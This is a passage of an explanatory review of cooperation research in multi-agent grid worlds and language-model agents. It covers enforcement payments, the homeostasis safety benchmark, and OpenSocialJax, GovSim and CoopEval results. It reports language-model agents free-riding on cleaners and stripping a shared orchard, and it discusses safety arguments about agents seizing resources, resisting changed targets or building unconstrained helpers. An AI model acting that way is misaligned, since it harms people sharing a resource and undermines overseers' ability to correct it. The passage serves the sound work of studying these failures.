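The difference matters because enforcement is itself a public good. In the earlier example, eight hunters each pay a soldier 0.5. If one of them stops paying, it keeps the 0.5, and the soldier still receives 3.5, enough to make soldiering worthwhile. If three stop, the soldier receives only 2.5 and does better by hunting. The expected payoff of each hunter it protected then falls from 6, not counting payments, to 3. Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Paying the soldier would stop hunters from free riding on its work, but each hunter can still free ride on the others' payments.

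Yaman and colleagues deal with this by assuming a metanorm, a norm that requires everyone to sanction others as the group's rules prescribe. They cite laboratory experiments and ethnographic studies as evidence that human groups have such norms. Experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter also inspired their model. In these, people could pay to punish those who had contributed little to a common fund. Many did, and contributions rose when the game was repeated. This is good evidence that people will sometimes enforce a norm at their own expense, but a weaker basis for assuming that agents which learn only from their own payoffs will do so, since they would not learn a metanorm from those payoffs.

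Compulsion also hides a problem with punishment. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, punishing cost the punisher money. In these games, the punisher keeps the fine, so a hunter that fines a forager 2.28 gains 2.28. If such fines were voluntary, agents would have no reason to hold back from punishing, but they would also gain by fining neighbours who had done nothing wrong. A voluntary version would need a way to stop agents robbing one another as well as a way to make them pay the soldiers.

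Other grid-world studies have let agents decide for themselves, though under easier conditions. In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents that Vinitsky and colleagues trained could choose whether to punish, but they received a bonus for following the group's pattern. In Clean Up, agents trained with the RESVO method learned how much reward to share with cleaners, but the apple reward that guided this decision did not fall when they shared. These agents did not face the hunter's choice between paying and keeping the money. A stricter test would deduct each payment from the payer's own return and let the payer refuse.

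### One norm and a ready-made list of jobs

All agents in a group follow the same matrix, so they never disagree about what deserves a reward. Yaman and colleagues describe the sanctioning as decentralised because the agents carry it out themselves, without a police force. But the search that selects the norm is centralised, since it uses the whole group's payoff and changes the rules for everyone at once.

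The researchers interpret this search as cultural group selection, in which customs spread because the groups that have them do well. They acknowledge that this requires groups to be sufficiently separate, and that they simulated only one group. They also say that norms have to evolve at the group level, because individuals would not otherwise take roles that earn them less reward. In support, they cite a 2019 study by Jane Wang and others, in which altruistic reward functions evolved only with selection between groups. None of this tests whether a good norm could arise from agents that each try to change the rules in their own favour.

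The right matrix of sanctions can steer agents into any role, useful or not. The norms in these experiments were useful because the search scored them by average payoff. Average payoff does not reflect how the payoff is divided, and the evolved payments were often low. When raids are certain and eight hunters each pay 0.28, the soldier receives 2.24, while a hunter with one soldier beside it keeps 5.72. Yaman and colleagues note that roles become stable even though agents may switch at every step, and that their model could be used to study social stratification.

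The agents learn which role to choose from a list written by the designers. An agent that picks "soldier" protects its neighbours at once, without having to learn to patrol or fight, and its neighbours can see its role without error. This isolates the problem of incentives, because if nobody guards the settlement, the agents cannot have failed to learn how. In Clean Up, agents can fail to learn how to clean, and anyone rewarding a cleaner would also have to judge from its behaviour whether it was cleaning.

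## Food sharing with limited needs: a safety benchmark drawn from biology and economics

In most of the games so far, an agent can never have too many apples. Living bodies, however, are harmed by too much heat, water or sugar as well as too little, so they keep each within a safe range, a process biologists call homeostasis. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) built nine small grid worlds to test whether artificial agents can stop when they have enough, look after several needs at once and leave food for others. They present these worlds as a benchmark for AI safety, where researchers have long worried about systems that increase one quantity without limit. The paper's fifth version, from November 2025, lists Pihlakas as the only author.

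### Scoring a need that an agent can satisfy

A bounded need has a lower and an upper threshold. An agent loses points when the food in its stomach, for example, falls below the first or rises above the second. Pihlakas and Pyykkö describe this rule in words and give no formula for the size of the penalty. In earlier food-and-drink worlds built with the same software, the penalty was a fixed amount multiplied by the size of the shortage, according to *Descriptions of the new gridworlds experiments*. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, suggests squaring the distance from a target:

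score = −Σᵢ wᵢ (vᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here vᵢ is the current level of need i, tᵢ is its target and wᵢ is its importance. Squaring makes the agent deal with its worst shortage first. Suppose it is 4 units short of water and 1 unit short of food, and both matter equally. A unit of water then improves its score by 7 and a unit of food by only 1, and no amount of food can make up for the missing water.

Some researchers instead reward the agent for reducing the distance, as *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) explains. An agent whose hunger doesn't change then loses no points, whereas under the formula above it loses points on every step.

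Other goals, such as collecting gold, have no upper threshold. Pihlakas and Pyykkö apply the economic principle of diminishing returns to these goals, so each further coin is worth less than the one before. A simple function with this property is ln(1 + g), where g is the number of coins. If an agent scores ln(1 + gold) + ln(1 + silver), five coins of each are worth 3.58, while ten gold coins and no silver are worth 2.40. If every coin were worth 1, both collections would score 10, and the agent could ignore whichever metal was harder to reach.

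### Two agents and ten units of food

Suppose two agents share ten units of food. The table shows what one more unit is worth to an agent that has already eaten x units, under four possible rewards.

| Reward | x = 0 | x = 4 | x = 5 | x = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded: x | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Diminishing returns: ln(1 + x) | +0.69 | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Need for five units: −(x − 5)² | +9 | +1 | −1 | −9 |
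| Need for five units, no penalty for excess | +9 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

With an unbounded reward, each agent does best by taking all ten units, but an agent that needs five does best by stopping at five. Eating all ten would give it a score of −25, the same as starving. Stopping at five leaves exactly enough for the other agent, so the two can share the food without caring about each other.

Diminishing returns are weaker. Two agents with this reward have a higher combined score when they share equally, but each still gains from every extra unit, so each would take all ten if it could. An agent will stop early only if it gains more by doing something else, such as collecting silver.

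The last row matters because the penalty for excess is easy to leave out. Without it, a full agent gains nothing by taking more but has no reason to stop, and even a tiny bonus for eating would make it keep going.

### The nine worlds and their baselines

| World | What it contains | Random agent | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food Unbounded | Food that is always worth eating | 0.76 | 19.9 |
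| Danger Tiles | Food, and cells that injure the agent | −0.9 | 19.85 |
| Predators | Food and wandering predators | −3.1 | 18.95 |
| Food Homeostasis | Penalties for hunger and overeating | −88.93 | 8.27 |
| Food Sustainability | Food that can run out for good | 8.6 | 0.95 |
| Food-Drink Homeostasis | Two bounded needs | −175.05 | 16.07 |
| Food-Drink Homeostasis, Gold | Two needs and one unbounded goal | −170.3 | 16.91 |
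| Food-Drink Homeostasis, Gold-Silver | Two needs and two unbounded goals | −168.98 | 17.47 |
| Food Sharing | Two agents and one food tile | −42.5 | 20.75 |

The scores are averages per step over 1,000 episodes of 400 steps. The map had 7 × 7 cells including the outer wall, which leaves 25 cells to move in. Neither agent learns. Pihlakas and Pyykkö intended the random agent's scores as a rough lower limit and the hand-written agent's scores as a rough upper limit. Scores from different worlds aren't comparable because they combine different rewards and penalties.

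An agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. It observes the map and signals from its own body, such as how full it is. According to the code's documentation, an agent on a food tile automatically eats on every step until it leaves or the food disappears (biological-alignment-benchmarks' *Biologically and economically aligned multi-objective multi-agent gridworld-based AI safety benchmarks*). An agent that finds food and stays put will therefore overeat. The designers randomise the layouts and use different ones for training and testing, so a trained agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

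### Danger, predators and food that runs out

In both Danger Tiles and Predators, the agent earns points for food and loses points for injuries. Danger Tiles is meant to test whether an agent can learn what is dangerous in a new place without first getting hurt many times. Since the baseline agents do not learn, their scores show only that the task is easy for an agent that already knows the rules.

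The predators move at random, but one that steps onto the agent stays there until the agent moves away. A good policy is to eat while the predators are elsewhere and leave as soon as one arrives, rather than keep eating despite the injuries or hide in a corner without food. The hand-written agent scored about 5 per cent less here than in Food Unbounded. This world has only one agent, so prey cannot protect each other as they can in Melting Pot.

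Food Sustainability has a regrowth rule like the one in Commons Harvest, but new food appears in random places. While the agent is eating from one tile, none of the other tiles can produce more. The score counts only food eaten. A good policy is to eat for a while, step off so that the food can spread, and never finish the last tile, whereas staying on the first tile is a bad policy.

The random agent scored about nine times as much as the hand-written one. Pihlakas and Pyykkö explain that the random agent took so long to find its first meal that food had by then grown all over the map. The hand-written agent used the same code in every world, which did not account sufficiently for regrowth. This world therefore has no useful upper limit for scores, since nobody knows how far 8.6 is from the best possible score. A lone agent that ruins its food supply is not free riding, because no other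 agent is there to take what it leaves.

### Food Sharing

Food Sharing is the only one of the nine worlds with two agents. It has a single food tile that never runs out, but only one agent can eat from it at a time. Both agents choose their moves at the same time, and the game carries them out in random order. The score has four parts: points for eating, a penalty for hunger, a penalty for moving, and a cooperation point each time the other agent eats.

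Under a good policy, each agent eats until it is full, steps aside and waits until it is hungry again. Turns should be fairly long because nobody eats during a swap. If a swap takes 2 steps, turns of 2 steps waste half the time, while turns of 20 steps waste about 9 per cent. Sharing fails if an agent is greedy and stays on the food tile, or is so timid that it starves beside it.

The cooperation score does not separate these cases well. If one agent eats on all 400 steps of an episode, it gets no cooperation points and its starving companion gets 400. If they divide the time equally and lose none in swapping, each gets 200. The total is 400 either way, so it measures how often an agent ate, not whether the two shared. The individual scores are also ambiguous, because an agent earns the same points for stepping aside as for being lost at the other end of the map. The hunger penalties would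 show the difference if researchers reported them for each agent.

Food Sharing does not test whether bounded needs lead agents to share, because it has no penalty for overeating, although that penalty is central to the rest of the benchmark. If a step of eating is worth f and a cooperation point is worth c, an agent that is already full gets f per step by staying on the tile and at most c per step, minus the penalty for moving, by leaving. If f is larger, it should stay however full it is. If c is sufficiently larger, it should leave, but because it earns points for the other agent's meals, not because it has had enough. Agents in Clean Up similarly clean more when they train on others' rewards.

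The 2024 paper's only two-agent results are the two averages in the table, −42.5 and 20.75. Pihlakas and Pyykkö did not break these down by agent or type of reward, or include a deliberately greedy agent for comparison. The project's code now also has agents trained with standard learning algorithms and one controlled by a language model. Its documentation describes further experiments with a million training steps and 100 trials for each combination of world, network configuration and model.

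### Whether agents stop when they have enough

An agent may not respect a limit built into its reward. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this with two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in a text-only version with no map and no second agent. On each step, the model read its current levels and replied with how much to consume. They told the model that small deviations from the target carried no penalty, and showed it its reward after every action. Each model played 10 trials of 100 steps per task.

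Both models largely succeeded when they had one need. With two needs, they often began well but then consumed far too much of one resource and neglected the other, even though the needs were independent. In one trial, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second resource at step 31, 20 at step 32 and 25 at step 33. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units in a single step, and its level of that resource was 10,984 units above the target.

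The models had a similar problem with diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its harvest between two resources for several steps, then switched entirely to the first and finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped significantly, but some trials still failed. Both models were small and much less capable than current ones, so the failure rates are weak evidence about the agents people use today. But the trials show that an agent can handle a limit for dozens of steps and then lose track of it, which a short test would miss.

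### Are agents with limited needs safer?

Pihlakas argues that bounded needs lower the stakes of all of an agent's actions. Once the agent has met its targets, it can rest, and it has no reason to seize more resources for a slightly higher score. It should also resist less when people change its targets, because it has no endless goal to protect. He considers bounded needs stricter than telling an agent not to try too hard, because excess counts against the goal itself.

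Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* supports part of this argument. If extra resources have diminishing value to an AI system, a fairly small offer can make cooperation more attractive than a risky attempt to take everything. In the ten-unit example, suppose an agent can fight for all the food, with a 50 per cent chance of winning and nothing if it loses. With an unbounded reward, it should refuse any offer below 5 units. With the logarithmic reward, it should accept as little as about 2.3 units, and with a need for five, as little as about 1.5, provided that it can leave any food it does not need after winning.

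But the ten-unit example was generous, because ten units were enough for both. Suppose there are only six. If both agents hold back, each gets three. An agent that grabs while the other holds back gets five and leaves one. If both grab, they again get three each, but lose a point in the scuffle. With the squared penalty, the first agent scores:

| First agent | Other agent holds back | Other agent grabs |
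|---|---|---|
| Holds back | −4 | −16 |
| Grabs | 0 | −5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which fear is a stronger motive than greed, because grabbing gains an agent 4 points if the other holds back but saves it 11 if the other grabs. The squared penalty removes a full agent's reason to compete for food but gives a hungry agent a strong one. Bounded needs therefore remove the conflict when there is enough for everyone, but not when there isn't.

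Pihlakas acknowledges much of this. He lists coordinating several homeostatic agents as an open problem and suggests that it will probably require a hierarchy of authority, with those at the top liable for unsafe actions below them. Such a hierarchy would have to come from outside the agents, like the compulsory payments in the settlement game. He also warns that an agent may put all its effort into a need nobody can meet, so some needs have to be abandoned. With six units and two hungry agents, somebody would have to decide which agent's need to abandon.

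Needs also recur: an agent that has eaten today will be hungry tomorrow, so it has a reason to guard the food source even while it is full. Pihlakas accepts that goals such as saving money or insuring against future risks can be unbounded, and relies on diminishing returns to limit them. But diminishing returns alone never make an agent stop, as the table of rewards showed.

A reader of Pihlakas's essay raised a different objection, that an agent with modest aims might build a helper without them. An AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips and dislikes effort could make a copy of itself that doesn't mind effort, and let the copy guard the paperclips obsessively. Pihlakas replied that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient, and that a properly designed agent would take into account the damage its helper did to its other goals. This reply assumes that the agent has other goals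 and that the helper would damage them.

Researchers could test the objection about scarcity with small changes to Food Sharing. If a step of eating restores four units of food and each step uses up one, an agent needs the tile a quarter of the time, and two agents can easily take turns. If eating restores only one and a half units, each agent needs the tile two-thirds of the time, so they cannot both stay fed. Researchers could restore the penalty for overeating, remove the cooperation points and train agents at both settings, to see whether any sharing at the first setting also occurs at the second.

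## Language-model agents in grid-world dilemmas: OpenSocialJax and related tests

Nearly all the agents described so far began with random actions and improved over thousands or millions of steps. A language model can play a grid world without training in it, because it can read the rules. At every step, a program called a harness describes the agent's situation in text, and the model replies with one action.

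Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble reasoning about a map drawn as a matrix of symbols, so the researchers instead described each nearby object in words and gave its coordinates. OpenSocialJax, which Guo and colleagues released in October 2026, uses newer models and does give them a symbol map. The map covers the 11 × 11 cells around the agent and comes with a list of the available actions and what each would do. The model replies with an action, a short reason, its current goal and at most one edit to its notes. If the reply is invalid, the agent stands still for that step.

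The model's weights do not change during play, so it can learn only through text it rereads later. The harness records what the agent's own actions did and summarises each finished trial. The agent adds free-form notes about how to play. At the end of a trial, it rewrites these notes as a short list of lessons and plans, and the harness discards the rest. If the agent draws a wrong lesson, it will read that lesson at every step of the next trial unless it corrects the entry.

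### Two familiar games with hidden rules

OpenCleanup keeps the basic dilemma of Clean Up but makes cleaning a puzzle. Waste comes in five hues and three shades. An agent has to turn dark waste into mid waste, then into light waste, before it can clear the tile to water. It picks up tools at four kinds of station, and its last two pick-ups, in order, form a pair. Seven of the 16 possible pairs do something useful: five each clear light waste of a different hue, one lightens dark waste and one lightens mid waste. There are 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 = 57,657,600 ways to assign the seven effects to pairs.

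This number is too large for an agent to memorise the answer, but the search is much smaller than the number suggests. One hue dominates the river, so an agent mostly needs three of the seven pairs. It can also form all 16 pairs with 17 well-chosen pick-ups, because each new tool makes a pair with the one before it. Most of its effort goes into walking between the stations and the river to test the pairs.

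In OpenHarvest, apples have five colours and pass through three visible stages: unripe, ripe and overripe. For each colour, one hidden order determines which stage is worth 1 point, which 0.5 and which 0.25. A second determines how fast an apple regrows, depending on the stage at which an agent ate the last one in that cell. Each of these ten orders, two per colour, has six possibilities, so there are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 rule sets.

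The agents' instructions include the rule that creates the dilemma, so the agents do not have to discover it. An eaten apple grows back only while other apples hang nearby, and a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial. Ignorance of this rule therefore cannot explain why agents strip a patch.

Guo and colleagues tested eight models in teams of five identical copies. Each model played three episodes per game, one for each of three random seeds. The seed sets the map and the hidden rules, which stay the same throughout an episode's five trials of up to 400 steps each. Each agent is told that only its own score counts. Agents cannot talk to one another or see one another's scores.

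### How cleaning became concentrated

Agents learned the tools quickly. In the first trial, most teams spent between a fifth and a third of their steps testing pairs. By the end of the second trial, they had learned nearly all the useful pairs they would ever know. The table gives the step at which a team ate its first apple and the number of tiles it cleared or lightened in the first 50 steps.

| Model | First apple, trial 1 | First apple, trials 2–5 | Early cleaning, trial 1 | Early cleaning, trials 2–5 |
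|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 157 | 47 | 7 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 145 | 74 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 142 | 94 | 3 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 170 | 75 | 6 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 390 | 257 | 0 | 8 |

Almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest returns and sustained them, but the returns of several other models gradually fell again. The harness preserves what agents have learned about the tools, so these declines must come from how the agents used that knowledge.

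To measure how widely a team shares the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculate the effective number of cleaners:

n = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)

Here sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste tiles the team clears. If all five agents clear equal amounts, each share is 0.2 and n is 5. If one agent clears everything, n is 1. If one agent clears 60 per cent and the other four clear 10 per cent each, the squared shares add up to 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.4, so n is 2.5 even though all five agents clean.

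The effective number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, a small model whose agents were still learning the tools. For GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, total cleaning and returns also fell between the second trial and the fifth, which suggests free riding. Both stayed high for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, as one would expect if the agents were dividing the work.

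Counting only cleared tiles may miss part of the work. The game's instructions define clearing a tile as turning light waste into water, so an agent that spends the trial lightening dark waste may not count as a cleaner at all. In one trial with GPT-6 Sol, an agent saw one teammate lighten 4 dark tiles, another lighten 11 mid tiles and a third clear 12 light ones. The effective number of cleaners among these three is 1 if only cleared tiles count, but about 2.6 if lightened tiles count equally. A fall in this number could partly reflect agents dividing the stages of cleaning better, although that would not explain why four models also earned less.

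The agents' notes show more directly how free riding spread. After the second trial, an agent in a GPT-6 Luna team wrote, "I ate 39 apples without firing or entering the river." One of its teammates had cleared 49 tiles in the same trial and eaten nothing. The first agent's lesson was accurate but incomplete, because the agent could not tell from its record how many of those apples would have grown without the cleaners. The lesson is also risky for the team, because five copies of one model can easily draw the same lesson and leave nobody to clean the river.

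However, an agent's notes do not always predict its behaviour. An agent run by GLM-5.3-Flash planned to fetch a tool quickly and clear some dark waste in the third trial, then cleared none.

### Why agents stopped sparing the orchard

Every team emptied the OpenHarvest orchard in every trial. Doing so at step 400 would be sensible, because apples left at the end are worth nothing, but most teams stripped it early. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it productive for much longer than the others. Its agents also chose their apples better:

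| Model | Payoffs known by the end | Apples eaten at the best stage | Points per apple | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 |

Dividing the return by the points per apple gives about 16 apples for each Claude agent and 13 to 14 for the others. Claude's agents earned about 50 per cent more than GPT-6 Luna's but ate only about a fifth more apples. More of their lead therefore came from eating apples at the right stage than from getting the orchard to produce more. The two are connected, since an apple left on the tree until a better stage also helps its neighbours regrow.

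After the first trial, one Claude agent that had seen a patch die wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." The orchard lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that holding back was not worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

Those rivals were copies of the same model, and many had started out with similar intentions. Each agent could see apples disappear but could not ask why. An agent has to eat some apples to learn the reward for each colour at each stage, so a teammate that was only testing the rules could look like one that was stripping the patch. Once an agent responds by eating faster, the others have reason to think that it is stripping the patch too.

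### One cooperative agent among four different models

Guo and colleagues also built a five-agent team in which Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Sol each controlled one agent. In OpenCleanup, Claude's agent did a growing share of the cleaning, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. The models that cleaned least gained most from the mixture, and Claude's agent earned far less than in an all-Claude team.

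Guo and colleagues conclude that one cooperative agent can sustain the river to its own disadvantage. In one trial, however, the agent noted that three of the other four were lightening waste, which left it to clear the light tiles, so it was not working alone.

The comparison with an all-Claude team also doesn't show that the agent would have earned more if it had stopped cleaning. In the OpenCleanup Schelling diagram, for which GPT-6 Luna played all the agents, a lone cooperator earned more than a defector in a group where everybody defected, because apples grow only if somebody cleans. As in Chicken, an agent gains by defecting when the others cooperate (greed) but not when they all defect (fear), so an agent whose partners refuse to clean may do best by cleaning for them. Measuring the agent's sacrifice would require a second run in which it stops cleaning.

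In the orchard, by contrast, the mixed team stripped the apples as fast as teams of the other models did, and Claude's return fell to their level. Its agent still chose apples at their most valuable stage but no longer left any to regrow. In one episode it wrote, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast," and in another, "Apples held back mostly go to others."

The outcomes differ because one hard-working agent can do much of the cleaning a river needs, whereas an orchard needs every agent to limit what it takes. If one agent holds back, another can eat what it leaves.

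A restrained agent can still protect an orchard if it can drive others away or fine them heavily, as trained agents did in Commons Harvest. In OpenHarvest, a hit from the beam sends the target back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps, but takes away no points. Claude's agent used the beam in one episode and noted that "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." The result may therefore reflect the weakness of the beam as much as the limits of a lone cooperator.

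### When "cooperative" means harmless

Language models may also tend not to use such a weapon. Mosquera and colleagues put three agents in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest. GPT-4 chose among high-level actions, such as going to a position or immobilising a named player, and GPT-3.5 handled most of the other reasoning. The researchers told some teams to be cooperative and others to be selfish, gave a third set no personality, and ran ten simulations of each.

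The agents without a personality earned the most, and the cooperative ones earned the least. Mosquera and colleagues attribute this mainly to the cooperative agents seldom attacking anyone, even when an attack would have kept an overharvester away from a tree. All the teams were about equally likely to approach the last apple on a tree, so the instruction changed how the agents treated one another but didn't make them more careful with the trees.

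In another test, the researchers told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was selfish and a danger to the apples. The other two then aimed 86 per cent of their attacks at him, so they could enforce restraint once they were told who the offender was. These models are old, and their scores indicate little about current ones, but their misreading of "cooperative" still shows that an instruction to cooperate does not guarantee a policy that helps the group. Researchers who build a Schelling diagram from such instructions need to check what the agents do.

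### How far three seeds can be trusted

Three seeds give only three maps and three rule sets per game, out of tens of millions. The five trials in an episode are also not independent, because each agent carries lessons from one trial to the next. Small differences between models, such as returns of 8.9 and 9.3 in OpenHarvest, are therefore not meaningful enough to interpret. Claude's lead is large enough to take more seriously. So is the failure to preserve the orchard, which eight models emptied in all 120 of their trials, although those trials used the same three orchards. The mixed-team results come from only three episodes per game.

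The effect of the ban on talking is harder to assess because Guo and colleagues did not run a version without it. They leave communication for future work. The closest evidence comes from simulations without a map.

### GovSim: fishing communities that can talk

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the agents take 10 tons each from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake refills. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. There is no grid, and an agent acts by stating how much it will take. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

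GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models, and its groups lasted all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs. Most of the smaller models used up the resource in the first month. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the better models from talking, overuse rose by 22 per cent. In most conversations, the agents had been agreeing on a catch limit, which OpenHarvest agents have no way to do.

Another change added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. Groups then survived four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues interpret this as the effect of asking "What if everybody does that?", but the sentence also gives the agent the sustainable catch, which weaker models often failed to calculate. The experiment does not separate the effect of moral reasoning from the effect of help with arithmetic.

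Talking may also change what a mixed group does. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of the GovSim work and combined DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o mini. They found that the stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave similarly. In the silent OpenHarvest arena, the influence ran the other way, and the most restrained model gave up. GovSim agents can talk, but they also see every catch, so they can hold an overfisher to account. Finding out which matters more would require adding talking and public catches to OpenHarvest separately.

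Newer models remain unreliable even when they can talk to each other. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in an extended fishery where agents starve if they catch too little. When there were enough fish for all, groups that could talk got through 12 rounds without starvation in 21 of 40 runs. Groups that could also write laws as computer code and vote on them succeeded in 30 of 40, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

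When the lake could not feed everyone, laws hardly helped. None of the 40 groups without laws avoided starvation, and only one group with laws did. Agents often proposed laws that would expel a member to reduce the catch, then voted them down. In a controlled test of one such law, 8 per cent of votes were in favour when a preview named the agent who would have to leave at once, and 55 per cent were in favour when the expulsion would happen later. Rehm also tried giving the group a reserve to share out, which raised success to 27.5 per cent and made proposals to expel members rare.

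Language-model agents showed a related weakness in the Concordia contest, where they met unfamiliar partners in text-based stories. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that agents struggled most where they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

### One program for every agent

A language model can also write a policy as a computer program, which then plays without consulting the model at each step. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write Python programs for Gathering and for a version of Clean Up in which an agent loses 1 point for each cleaning shot. One program controlled all ten agents and could see the whole map. The model revised its program three times, each time after receiving the results of a test.

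In some runs the model received only the average reward, while in others it also received measures such as equality and sustainability. For Gemini in Clean Up, the extra measures raised the group's reward per step from 1.79 to 2.75. Gallego explains that teams with too few or too many cleaners can have the same low reward but need opposite corrections. Too few cleaners leave the orchard bare, which lowers sustainability, while too many leave a large group giving up reward to clean, which lowers equality. There were only three runs of each kind and their results overlapped, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

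Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, added a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, that rewrote the instructions, feedback and helper functions given to the program-writing model. The goal was either the group's total reward or the return of its worst-off agent. Under the second goal, the coding agent always introduced an explicit fairness mechanism, usually a rota: each agent's number and the current step determine whose turn it is to clean. With Gemini writing the programs, this gave the following results:

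| Goal | Group reward per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 3.20 | 0.55 |
| Best return for the worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 |

The worst-off agent earned 290, close to the average of 316 implied by the group reward. A high return therefore did not require permanent cleaners in this version of Clean Up. Rotation reduced the group reward by about 1 per cent.

These results suggest that language models can devise a good division of work when they know the rules and control the whole team. They do not show that separate agents would cooperate. As Gallego points out, when one program decides for everybody, the individual temptation to defect disappears and the task becomes a scheduling problem. The agents in OpenCleanup had to arrive at a plan separately and without speaking, and each could then gain by ignoring it and leaving the cleaning to others.

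### Making cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested ways to change that incentive. They used four small games with payoff tables, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and told six models to maximise their own points. The tests covered these mechanisms:

- Repetition: the same players meet again and remember recent rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners but can see what a new partner did before.
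- Mediation: players may hand their decision to a mediator, whose plan is public and can depend on who else has done so.
- Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on what each one does.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
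|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation (two versions) | 0.23 and 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, which their instructions and the payoffs favored. The improvement after selection means that cooperation under these mechanisms does not depend on generous models that others can exploit. In theory, each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among self-interested players, so the poor results for reputation come from how the models used it.

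OpenSocialJax already has a weak form of repetition, since the same five agents meet in five trials. In the repeated games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, so no player knew which would be the last. An OpenSocialJax agent reads at every step which of the five trials it is in, so it knows when the others will lose their chance to retaliate. It also sees only part of what the others do, and it cannot punish one free rider by stopping cleaning without hurting everybody.

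Contracts would be a more direct remedy for OpenCleanup. Harvesters could agree to pay cleaners, much as Yaman and colleagues required hunters to pay soldiers. The harness already tracks the tiles that agents clear, but the contract would have to define the work carefully. If it paid only for cleared tiles, agents that lighten dark waste would earn nothing, even though their work is also necessary.

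## What scores in these environments measure, and whether results carry over

Most studies of these worlds report returns. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) also looked at what their agents did, to test whether a high return is a sign of cooperation. They trained small language models, with two to four billion adjustable weights, to play Clean Up, Commons Harvest and the two-player cooking game Overcooked-AI.

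Without training, the models scored zero when they had to choose single steps and turns. In Clean Up, one of them fired the cleaning beam on 95.8 per cent of its moves but never turned to face the waste. These agents would have scored high on a count of cleaning shots, although the team ate no apples.

Mao and Perrault then let the models choose from a menu of short tasks, such as cleaning a particular patch of dirt, and an ordinary program worked out the steps. Each agent had its own small set of trainable weights on top of a shared model. Training compared several runs of the game, and every agent in run k learned from the same number:

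Aₖ = (Rₖ − average R) ÷ standard deviation of R

Here Rₖ is the team's total reward in run k, so the lazy agent problem recurs. If one cook delivers seven soups while the other stands still, and seven is more than usual, training makes both behaviors more likely.

| Game | Team's average score | What the trained agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, each cook can reach everything | 6.8 soups | No hand-offs; one cook chose to wait 72% of the time |
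| Overcooked, each cook lacks something | 7.6 soups | Passed items across the counter |
| Clean Up, seven agents | 93 apples | Three cleaned, three ate, one hardly moved |
| Commons Harvest, seven agents | 98 apples | About two harvested while the rest waited |

When each cook from the first kitchen played alone, one delivered 4 soups and the other 2. That total of 6 is nearly as many as the pair delivered together, so the cooks don't seem to have helped each other much. This also suggests that the second cook was less idle than its waiting made it seem. In the other kitchen, a cook playing alone delivered nothing, so every soup there required a hand-off.

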